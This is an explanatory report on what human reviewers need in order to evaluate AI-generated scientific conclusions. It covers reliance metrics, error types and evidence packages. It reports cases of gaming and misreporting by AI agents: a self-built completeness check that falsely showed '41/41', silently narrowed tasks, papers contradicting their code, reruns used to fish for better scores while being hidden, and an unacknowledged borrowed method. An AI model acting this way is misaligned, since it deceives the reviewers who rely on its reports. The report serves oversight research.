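# What human reviewers need to evaluate AI-generated scientific conclusions

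## What counts as a meaningful review of an AI-generated scientific conclusion?

An AI research system is software, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out part or all of a scientific investigation. It may search the literature, write and run analysis code, propose explanations and write up the result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts these systems by how much of the work they do. An assistant helps with single tasks under close human direction, while an agentic system plans and executes a multi-step computational project. A self-driving laboratory selects and runs physical experiments within a defined domain. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses and revises them as results come in.

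Whatever the type, a reviewer eventually has to decide whether to believe the output. The reviewer knows the field and can accept a conclusion, reject it or send it for further tests. A conclusion is a scientific statement, such as a causal effect or a theorem, that its author, human or machine, presents as established by evidence. Most conclusions rest on several claims, which are single statements that someone can check.

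Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, illustrates what reviewers may be asked to evaluate. A scientist supplies a dataset and an open-ended objective. Kosmos runs data-analysis and literature-search agents in parallel for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook (a file that holds code together with its output). Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that an average run involves 42,000 lines of executed code and 1,500 papers. Mathematicians receive a different kind of output. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs came with a computer-checkable version, and the rest may still contain errors.

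### Three kinds of claim

Mitchener and colleagues sorted the statements in Kosmos reports by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation that combines the two. One of their cases shows why this sorting matters. A research group had cooled mice by activating neurons that regulate body temperature, and the cooled mice had smaller brain injuries than the controls. Kosmos's task was to find what might explain the protection, using measurements of small molecules from the animals' brains.

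The AI's data-analysis claim was that in cooled brains the precursors of nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) fell while finished nucleotides rose. A reviewer can check that by analysing the measurements. Its literature claim was that cells short of oxygen or warmth save energy by recycling nucleotides, which a reviewer can check by reading papers. Its interpretation was that the cooled brains had probably stepped up recycling rather than built more nucleotides from scratch. No single number or paper can settle that. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset held only levels at one moment, whereas telling recycling from fresh synthesis takes measurements of flow over time. A reviewer could therefore confirm the first two claims and still lack grounds for the interpretation, which is the part a reader would remember.

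### A verdict that depends on the truth

A review is meaningful if the reviewer is more likely to reject the conclusion when it is wrong than when it is right. Signing off after a glance at the abstract doesn't meet this standard, and neither does being equally suspicious of everything a machine wrote.

Suppose an AI system delivers 100 conclusions, of which 80 are right. The table compares four reviewers.

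| Reviewer | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Share right among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous: accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Random: rejects a quarter, regardless of truth | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Discriminating: rejects 70% of the wrong and 10% of the right | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Strict: rejects 90% of the wrong and 30% of the right | 56 | 2 | 97% |

A reviewer who rejects 25 of 100 conclusions at random may seem to be scrutinizing them, but the remaining 75 are no more reliable than the original 100. A reviewer who can tell sound conclusions from unsound ones rejects only 22, and the remaining 78 are much more reliable.

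Two numbers describe each reviewer. The share of errors caught is the fraction of wrong conclusions that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of right conclusions that the reviewer rejects. Together they fix what an acceptance is worth:

odds of being right after acceptance = odds before × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − share of errors caught)

The odds that a conclusion is right before review are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The discriminating reviewer multiplies these odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which gives 12 to 1, so 92% of the conclusions that pass review are right. For the random reviewer, both rates are 25%, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same. The formula also separates the reviewer's contribution from the AI system's. If only half the conclusions had been right before review, the discriminating reviewer's multiplier would still be 3, but only 75% of those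 that passed would be right.

Counting correct verdicts is a poor substitute for these two rates. The credulous reviewer gives the correct verdict on 80 of 100 conclusions without catching one error. The strict reviewer is correct on only 74, because this reviewer rejects 24 sound conclusions along with 18 bad ones. A laboratory's preference between them depends on how much harm it would suffer from accepting a false conclusion and from rejecting a true one.

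Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the same distinction in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, using signal detection theory, a framework for judgments based on noisy evidence. They separate sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of apparent evidence for one. The textbook version of the theory assumes that the evidence from right and from wrong conclusions follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the discriminating and the strict reviewer have the same sensitivity, but the strict one needs less evidence to reject a conclusion. An aid that makes reviewers warier may therefore raise the share of errors they catch without making them better at telling right conclusions from wrong ones. If an experiment reports only errors caught, readers can't tell whether reviewers became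 better at judging conclusions or only warier.

Another way to define good review is by the reviewer's situation. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions matter because a rejection has no effect if nobody acts on it, and a reviewer without access to the evidence can do little better than guess. But a conscientious expert with full authority may still miss the error, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes inconsistent benefits from training overseers or adding confidence scores to a system's output. A better test is whether the reviewer's verdicts are correct, but it only works where someone knows the truth. Experimenters ensure this by planting errors or using questions with settled answers, neither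 of which closely resembles a new scientific conclusion.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is a reviewer's stated belief that an AI system is reliable, while reliance is whether the reviewer follows its output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

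People's self-reported trust in an AI system, or reliance on it, is only loosely related to how they respond to its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues tested 223 dermatologists on images of skin lesions and found that trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how people behaved and no evidence that their behaviour was correct.

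Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. To measure both, Schemmer and colleagues have each participant answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They drop the cases in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, since these show nothing about who relied on whom. Two ratios remain:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
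- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are informative only together, because someone who ignores all advice scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and someone who copies everything scores the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a text classifier whose advice was deliberately wrong half the time. The 100 people who saw advice without explanations switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and resisted incorrect advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to incorrect advice about 28% of the time, so whether they switched hardly depended on whether the advice was correct. This makes the 71.9%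 figure weaker evidence that people could recognise wrong advice than the paper suggests.

The dermatologists were less willing to change their answers. Küper and colleagues showed each of them 24 cases and gave wrong advice in five. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 10.0% of cases (139 of 1,384; relative AI reliance). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it in 85.6% of cases (487 of 569; relative self-reliance). They were therefore slightly more likely to follow wrong advice than right advice, although the scoring exaggerates the difference. Participants answered on a slider, and any position near the middle counted as wrong, so a small shift could make a right answer wrong, while a wrong answer often needed a larger shift to become right. On a finer measure of movement along the slider,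 the dermatologists moved slightly more towards correct advice than towards wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, compared with the 79% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

A score that combines the two ratios can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found in an experiment that explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, but it detected no difference between their effect on following correct advice and their effect on following incorrect advice.

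It is unclear how much of this applies to a scientist reviewing a Kosmos report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them tested lay people or crowd workers. A deeper mismatch is that both ratios require a first answer from the reviewer. A reviewer who meets a new mechanism for brain protection seldom has one, and would have to do some of the scientific work to get it.

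### Re-derivation and audit

A reviewer can re-derive a conclusion by doing the work again without seeing how the AI did it, or audit it by following the AI's own record from a claim back to its evidence.

Mitchener and colleagues used re-derivation to test Kosmos. They gave scientists 102 statements from three reports and withheld the code and the cited papers. The scientists marked a statement "Supported" if their own analysis or literature search confirmed it and "Refuted" if they reached a different result; they marked 79.4% "Supported". This method makes the review more independent, because a reviewer who has not seen the AI's reasoning cannot be swayed by it. However, it does not show how the AI reached its conclusion. If a system tries twenty analyses and reports only the one that gave a good result, a reviewer who repeats that analysis will get the same answer and learn nothing about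 the other nineteen. A mismatch is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have made the mistake, or the reviewer and the AI may have made different but defensible choices.

An auditor would find the nineteen if the system saved them. An audit also exposes citations to papers that do not contain the claim, and code that silently drops half the samples. It tends to miss a bad plan that was carried out correctly. Every step in the record may check out even though the method was wrong for the question, or a paper that contradicts the conclusion may be missing from the record because the search never found it. A reviewer who follows the system's steps may also stop noticing where it could have chosen differently.

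For claims from the data or the literature, each of the two methods makes up for much of the other's weakness. Interpretations are harder to review because the reviewer has to think of a rival explanation and ask whether the evidence excludes it. In the mouse case, the objection about levels and flows required knowledge of what such measurements can show, and neither rerunning the notebooks nor tracing the citations would have produced it.

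### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

A successful check of the mouse study could establish one of three things about its result. The result is reproducible if a reviewer runs Kosmos's notebook on the same measurements and gets the same numbers. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of those measurements, perhaps with a different statistical test, give similar results. It is replicable if another laboratory cools new mice and finds the same shift in nucleotides.

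Mitchener and colleagues offer some evidence of robustness. The research group had analysed the same data separately, and nine of the fifteen molecules that ranked highest in Kosmos's analysis were also in the group's top fifteen, with almost identical estimates of the changes. This agreement has no bearing on replicability, because both analyses would share any problem in the data, such as a mislabelled sample or an unusual set of five or six mice per condition. Repeating the measurement in new mice would not fix the problem with the interpretation, because the measurement records levels and not flows.

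### How an AI author differs from a colleague

Peer reviewers have always worked with partial information, and few of them rerun a colleague's code. Reviewing AI-generated conclusions therefore differs partly in degree, most obviously in the volume of work to check. To estimate how much labour the AI system Kosmos saves, Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete one data analysis. At those rates, an average run, which finishes in half a day, represents about four months of full-time work. A reviewer would need about the same time to redo everything that fed into the reports. The rates are assumptions and a reviewer need not repeat every dead end, but routine full re-derivation is clearly impractical.

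Fluent prose offers reviewers few cues that an analysis is flawed. A colleague who misuses a technical term or glosses over the methods gives the reviewer a reason to look harder, but a language model can write equally polished prose about a sound analysis and a flawed one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the ability to detect relevant cues among the preconditions for monitoring an AI system. DeBardeleben adds that a fluent explanation can make many true statements and still end in a claim that the evidence does not support. His essay argues this point but does not measure how often it happens.

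An editor can put a reviewer's question to a human author, who may remember, for example, discarding the third batch of samples, and whose reputation suffers if the answer proves false. DeBardeleben argues that present AI agents cannot be held accountable in this way because their conduct today has no consequences for their future. A model can generate answers about a finished run, but unless it works from a saved record of that run, each answer is new text that may sound equally plausible whatever happened. Asking a second model is a limited remedy because models with similar training data can make the same mistake.

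## How do AI-generated conclusions go wrong while looking right?

A reviewer who can't spend four months redoing a Kosmos run has to choose what to check, and a sensible choice depends on which errors AI systems tend to make. This section covers errors that AI systems made on their own, not ones that experimenters planted to test reviewers. Many of them are hard to see in the finished report.

### False statements in a report full of citations

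The 79.4% accuracy that Mitchener and colleagues report for Kosmos is an average over three kinds of statement. Scientists checked 102 statements and confirmed 85.5% of those from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature and 57.9% of the interpretations. The only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19.

The figure for interpretations is based on 19 statements. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%, compared with 74% to 92% for data analysis. The gap between the two is still probably real. If interpretations and data analyses were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but statements from the same report share a dataset and a plan, so the calculations understate the uncertainty.

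Edison Scientific, which sells Kosmos, chose the three reports, which it calls representative, and extracted and sorted the statements before they were graded. Other reports could have given a better or worse result, and a developer has an obvious interest in a better one. The grading also weighted trivial and central statements equally. Kosmos dates from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones available then. The order of the three rates is more likely to hold for newer models than the rates themselves, because interpretations are harder to settle, as the mouse case showed.

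A conclusion usually depends on several claims all being right. If *n* independent claims are each right with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are right is *pⁿ*. For five data-analysis claims at the Kosmos rate, this is 0.855⁵, or about 46%. A more typical chain might contain three data claims, one literature claim and one interpretation, which lowers the chance to 0.855³ × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 30%. To be 90% sure that five claims are all right, a reviewer would need each to be about 98% reliable.

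Real claims are seldom independent. A mislabelled column spoils every claim that depends on it, so errors cluster in some conclusions and are absent from others. If the five claims were always either all right or all wrong, the chance that all are right would be 85.5%. Some conclusions also hold even when one supporting claim is wrong. The 46% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Kosmos's conclusions are right, but it shows why a conclusion that needs five correct statements can be much less reliable than each statement alone.

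### Right answers that do not come from the data

An AI system can also reach a true answer without using the evidence it claims to have analysed. In one run reported in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. They had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, because it was the only plausible option left, and received full marks on the benchmark.

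To find out how often this happens, Zhang and Li changed the data and watched whether the answer changed too. For each question they first fixed a reference statistic that decides the answer, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a given gene. They then made three edited versions of the data files:

- A *null* version shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames some labels. The data support the same answer as before.
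- A *withdrawal* version removes what the question depends on, for example the gene itself or the comparison group. The data no longer support any answer.
- A *flip* version reverses the evidence, for example by moving a gene's activity to another cell type. The data now support a different option.

Zhang and Li recomputed the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked, then started a new run of the same agent on each version. During development, one agent found a file name left in a compressed file's header and worked out from it that two genes had been swapped. Zhang and Li then rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program.

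Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of cases in which the agent does all of the following:

1. gives the correct answer on the original data;
2. changes its answer, or states that the data cannot decide, when the evidence is gone;
3. switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence points the other way.

The null version serves as a separate control for answers that change for no good reason.

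Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models averaged 95% accuracy on 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity cell by cell. They averaged 83% with no data. Their evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts only correct answers that also respond properly when the evidence changes, was 41%, so more than half of their correct answers failed that test. Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but often relied on what they already knew about a familiar gene instead.

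Nearly all the answers on the original data were right, so the 41% is not a failure rate for conclusions. The measure also requires three runs to go well, so ordinary inconsistency between runs lowers it. The questions are an unusual selection. Of the 193 in the benchmark's scientific-discovery set, only 22 could be settled by a reference statistic, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the data contradicted the benchmark's own answer.

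Still, the finding matters most to reviewers when a new dataset contradicts the textbook. Recall is usually correct on textbook biology, but a new dataset is interesting partly because it may contradict what is already known. When it does, an agent that falls back on the expected answer will report the familiar result alongside its analysis.

A reviewer who wants to know whether an answer depended on the data has to change the data and run the system again. Zhang and Li give a short proof that no evaluator can tell from the original run alone. For any record and answer, two agents could have produced exactly that record on the original data and yet behave differently on edited data, one following the new data and the other repeating its old answer. An evaluator who sees only the record would have to give both agents the same verdict.

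### Papers that do not match the work behind them

The questions in that test had short answers, whereas a research paper leaves much more room for mismatches between the text and the work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *Into the Unknown*, when they gave AI agents 15 unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, each proposed at least one follow-up to one of their own papers and stated what it would have to show to succeed. The subjects ranged from plasma physics to quantum computing, and all the work could be done in code. Nine agents received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and could return to their work up to five times. They produced 135 papers.

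None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and only 21 passed the integrity check, which tests whether a reader can believe the paper at all. For example, a paper's numbers must trace to the logs and its method must match the code. The agents knew these rules in advance. Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 described something different from what their code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these faults.

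An AI agent can make a false claim of completeness without obviously inventing anything. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but built it from the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews of its own work. A reviewer who asked for proof of completeness would have received the same count, and could have found the gap only by comparing the runs with the plan.

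Lee and colleagues read the step-by-step records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking of this kind in 58. In 34, the agent recognised a shortfall and wrote it up instead of fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the task without saying so. For a given agent, longer runs were not associated with higher pass rates.

The figure of 21 passing papers depends partly on a strict pass mark, since one failed item fails the paper. If a paper needs only 90% of the integrity items, 31 of the 135 pass, which is still under a quarter. The choice of judge is a bigger problem. Scientists set the conditions, but the grading was done by an AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine contestants and ranked first. When Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026, *Beyond fabrication*) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, twice as many of them passed. Both judges ranked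 the groups of developers in the same order, so the comparison between groups looks more reliable than the count. Nobody has settled which judge is closer to a human expert.

Invention of data may be becoming less common, but the evidence is indirect. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which older coding agents produced fabricated or unverified results in roughly 80% of cases, sometimes by substituting simulated output for an experiment that had crashed. In another benchmark, Lee and colleagues flagged hard-coded results, meaning numbers typed into the code and presented as computed, in only two of 135 submissions. The two benchmarks define their categories differently, so these figures don't show a fall from 80% to 1%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers they labelled by hand were real values taken from the wrong place,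 so a reviewer who looks only for made-up data will miss many errors.

The submissions also often lacked the materials for a proper check. In 128 of the 135, required files or records were missing or inadequate, including plans written before the tests and lists of everything the agent had tried.

### The best of many runs

A paper can mislead even when every number in it is genuine and correctly copied, because the agent may have left out less flattering ones. The research organisation Epoch AI found this in InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to improve how a language model learns after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised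 chips and no internet access. The human benchmark was SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes.

Both agents struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the practice would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether to call this cheating, confusion or incoherence, but the distinction makes little difference to a reviewer.

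If a useless method's scores vary from run to run along a bell curve, the best of five independent runs will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the method's true average, and the best of ten about 1.5. Similarly, an agent that tries twenty independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Near-identical reruns are not fully independent, so the effect on the InnovationEval scores may have been smaller, though in the same direction.

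On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO had produced. When Epoch counted only the legitimate part of the method and allowed for its slower training, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Rerunning the chosen version would have been a simple first test in both cases, because a lucky score tends to drop when the experiment is repeated.

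The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They explained at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work the methods drew on. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested later, got the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. The SDPO paper was probably in its training data, and it searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given, yet its write-up did not mention SDPO. An expert who did not know the SDPO paper could have taken the method for a discovery.

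Reviewers have reason to start out sceptical about the novelty of AI research done by agents. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that agents produced for AI research tasks, and only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after manual review. Most of the improvements came from combining established techniques. The tasks rewarded high scores, not originality, so this result is weak evidence about agents that try to find something new in biology or physics.

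InnovationEval found that capable agents reported selectively when honest progress was difficult, but it used only one task and a few runs, so it can't establish how often agents do this.

### Evidence too weak for the conclusion

An agent can report everything it did and still draw a conclusion that the evidence can't support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by giving an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public. The people who wrote that paper then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing.

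Kirgis and colleagues did this for two papers, and the original authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The engineering was sound enough, and the agents had proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, saw no effect, and presented that as a finding. The graders' complaints included arbitrary choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

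A negative result from a small study can look as rigorous as one from a large study, so it helps to work out what each is worth. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. After a negative result,

odds that the effect exists = odds before × (1 − power) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

If a real effect has a 50% chance of existing and the false-positive rate is 5%, a study with 90% power that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 10%. A study with 20% power lowers it only to 46%, so the reader has learned almost nothing. The sentence "we found no effect" may be true in both papers. The studies differ in the smallest effect they could reliably have detected, and a reviewer should ask for that figure whenever an AI system reports that something does not work.

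As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents' own review process ran for dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, and neither agent changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. Caveats normally make a paper look more careful, but here they took the place of better experiments, and a reader could learn this only from the history of drafts and reviews.

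The study covers only two papers, so it shows how such work fails better than how often. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one system. A bigger limitation for this section is that neither paper fooled the graders, who had two advantages that a typical reviewer may lack. They had spent months on the same question, and the papers were densely written, whereas later systems may write more clearly.

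### Which figures predate the newest models

The MLR-Bench and Kosmos measurements are the oldest, and neither should be taken as an error rate for current systems. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their tests, and the main InnovationEval runs used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models now have successors.

*Into the Unknown* covers both older and newer models, and their results differ widely. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4 of 15. The other seven agents passed in only 6 of 105 attempts, all of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. An average over the nine agents therefore makes the newest ones look worse than they are. Even so, half of the papers by Astra and Opus 5.5 failed, and a reviewer given one of their papers would not know whether it was one that failed.

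### What would expose each error

| Type of error | What the reader sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False data claim | A precise number with a notebook behind it | An independent analysis of the same data |
| False literature claim | A confident statement with a citation | Reading the cited paper and searching for contrary ones |
| Unsupported interpretation | A mechanism that fits the confirmed findings | A rival explanation, and a test of whether the data exclude it |
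| Compounded error | A chain of claims that each seem likely | A list of the claims the conclusion needs, with a check on each |
| Answer recalled, not derived | A correct or expected answer after a proper-looking analysis | A new run with the evidence removed or reversed, or with names hidden |
| Work claimed but not done | A statement that all experiments are complete | The original plan set against the logs and output files |
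| Mismatch between paper and code | A clear, conventional methods section | Reading the code beside the description of the method |
| Selective reporting | One strong result | The scores of every run, and a fresh run of the chosen version |
| Oversold novelty | A detailed account of a new mechanism | A search for earlier work, and a test with the mechanism switched off |
| Underpowered negative result | "We found no effect", with suitable caveats | The smallest effect the study could reliably have detected |

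## What record must come with a conclusion so that an expert can check it?

Many of the errors described so far are not visible in the finished report. A reviewer can find them only with additional material, such as the original plan, the logs or the scores of every run. This material is part of the run record, which is the saved data, code, outputs, searches and decisions of an AI system's work, including what failed and what the system dropped. A full run record is usually too long to read, so a reviewer needs an evidence package, which contains the parts of the record that bear on one conclusion, arranged so that each claim can be traced to its source. The documented path from a claim to the particular data, run or passage behind it is usually called provenance.

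An invented example shows what the record should contain. Suppose an AI system analyses a cancer dataset and reports: "High expression of the gene GX7 predicts shorter survival (hazard ratio 1.4, 412 patients)." Expression is how active a gene is, and a hazard ratio of 1.4 means that, at any given time, patients with high expression die at 1.4 times the rate of the others.

With only this sentence, a reviewer can do one useful calculation, which is how many deaths the result needs to be significant at the 5% level. If half the patients count as "high", the standard error of the log hazard ratio is roughly 2 ÷ √(number of deaths), so a ratio of 1.4 is significant only if at least about 136 of the 412 patients died. The sentence doesn't give the number of deaths, so the reviewer can't tell whether the result passes even this test.

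### From a list of claims to a rerun

The package starts with a list of the claims that the conclusion rests on. For GX7 these might be that 412 patients had usable data, that the hazard ratio was 1.4, that it held after adjustment for age and tumour stage, and that earlier papers link GX7 to tumour growth. The reviewer can use the list to see which claims matter most, though it doesn't verify any of them. The conclusion can survive if the claim about earlier papers is false, but if the claim about adjustment is false, GX7 may be no more than a marker of late-stage disease. The reviewer can also spot a gap, because "predicts" suggests future patients and none of the claims is about them.

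Each claim then needs a link to the run or passage behind it. The link for the hazard ratio should lead to a line in an output file, not to a folder of results. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a link should also state which value the system read and what comparison it made. In one of the paper's illustrations, a draft reports a score of 87.4 but the linked table contains 84.7. With such links, the reviewer of the GX7 report can quickly confirm that the adjusted analysis produced 1.4, but not that the analysis was sound.

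The next item is the data, with a list of exclusions and the reason for each. Suppose the dataset held 530 patients and the system left out 118, of whom 62 had no expression measurement and 56 died within 90 days of surgery. Of the remaining 412, 180 died. The reviewer can work out a 95% confidence interval of about 1.05 to 1.88 and a p-value of 0.024, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if GX7 had no association with survival. Leaving out the early deaths is defensible, since the surgery may have caused them, but it could change the answer. With the data, the reviewer can put those 56 patients back or redo the whole analysis independently.

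Code and a description of the software environment, including package versions and any random seeds, let an expert rerun the analysis, though shared files don't always run. If the rerun gives 1.4, the result is reproducible, but the method may still be wrong, because a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. Without the version numbers, a mismatch is hard to interpret, because a package may have changed a default setting since the original run. The expert can also read the code to see how the analysis defined "high", for instance as above the median.

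Some decisions don't appear in any code file because a language model made them during the run. For these, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model's name and version, the exact input, the settings, the rule for turning its output into an action, and the action itself. The prompt matters a good deal in the GX7 case because "Test whether GX7 predicts survival" and "find a gene that predicts survival" can produce identical code, but only the second starts a search. An expert also needs the model version and prompts to rerun the system on altered data, as Zhang and Li did.

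### Analyses tried and dropped

Suppose the record shows that GX7 was one of 166 genes that the system tested in the same way, each at the 5% level. If none of the 166 genes had any association with survival and the tests were independent, then

expected false positives = 166 × 0.05 ≈ 8

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁶ > 99.9%

About four of the 166 genes (166 × 0.024) would do at least as well as GX7 by luck alone. A reviewer who saw only the GX7 result would take its p-value of 0.024 as moderate evidence, but would give it very little weight after learning of the other 165 tests. The Bonferroni correction, a common one, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0003, and with 180 deaths a gene would need a hazard ratio of about 1.7 to pass.

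The dropped results can also support a conclusion. Chance alone would produce about eight false positives among 166 genes tested at the 5% level. Nine passes would be close to that number, but if 60 genes passed, chance would be a poor explanation for most of them. Genes often rise and fall together, so the tests in a real study would not be independent. The expected number of false positives would be the same, but they would tend to occur in clusters, so a high count would be weaker evidence than if the tests were independent.

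The system may also have analysed GX7 in several ways, with different cut-offs for "high" or different exclusions. These analyses overlap too much for the same calculation to apply, but an expert can use them to check whether the result depends on those choices. A ratio that stays near 1.4 under every reasonable cut-off is more believable than one that is 1.4 with the median as the cut-off but 1.1 with others.

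Software outside the agent should log each analysis as it starts, because a list of dropped analyses compiled later may be incomplete. DeBardeleben argues that provenance has to be recorded from an agent's first action, since reconstructing it after a long run is unreliable. A list compiled at the end of the GX7 run could miss 165 genes, just as the "41/41" count in *Into the Unknown* missed four experiments.

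### Human interventions and known limits

People often steer these systems, so the package should also include their decisions. Suppose a scientist saw an initial hazard ratio of 1.2, then told the system to leave out the early deaths, and the ratio rose to 1.4. The data, code and final number would be the same as if the exclusion had been planned from the start, but a reviewer should be far more suspicious of the result. Yin and colleagues also want approvals, pauses and changes of direction logged because a later automatic step can overwrite a human correction without anyone noticing. With a record of interventions, the reviewer also knows whom to question.

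The last item is a statement of known limits. General caveats are easy to write, as the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues showed. A useful statement includes how each limit could change the conclusion. "Treatment is unknown for 140 patients, and if those with high GX7 expression received less of it, the true ratio is lower than 1.4" gives a reviewer something to investigate. Reviewers can check the statement against the rest of the package. For example, a report that mentions its modest sample size but not its search through 166 genes has omitted its most serious limit.

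With all eight items, the reviewer can establish whether the result is reproducible, how robust it is, and how much searching came before it. The reviewer still can't tell whether GX7 predicts survival in other patients, because every item describes the same group of people.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

Links between claims and results may seem like routine bookkeeping, but AI systems often get them wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers that AI agents wrote for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark and tried to trace each one through the agent's files. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors and not results. The other 211 divided as follows:

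| What the annotators found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| The value exists, but for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| No source in the available files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The sample included extra numbers that were likely to be traceable, and after correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at 81%. Their figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all the numbers in these papers lacked support. Among the misplaced values, some were standard deviations reported as means, or baseline scores reported as the new method's. One quantum computing paper gave a multiplier of 1.57 that the annotators could find only in a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. The other six numbers had no source, but they were not necessarily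 invented, since an agent may have computed a value and never saved it.

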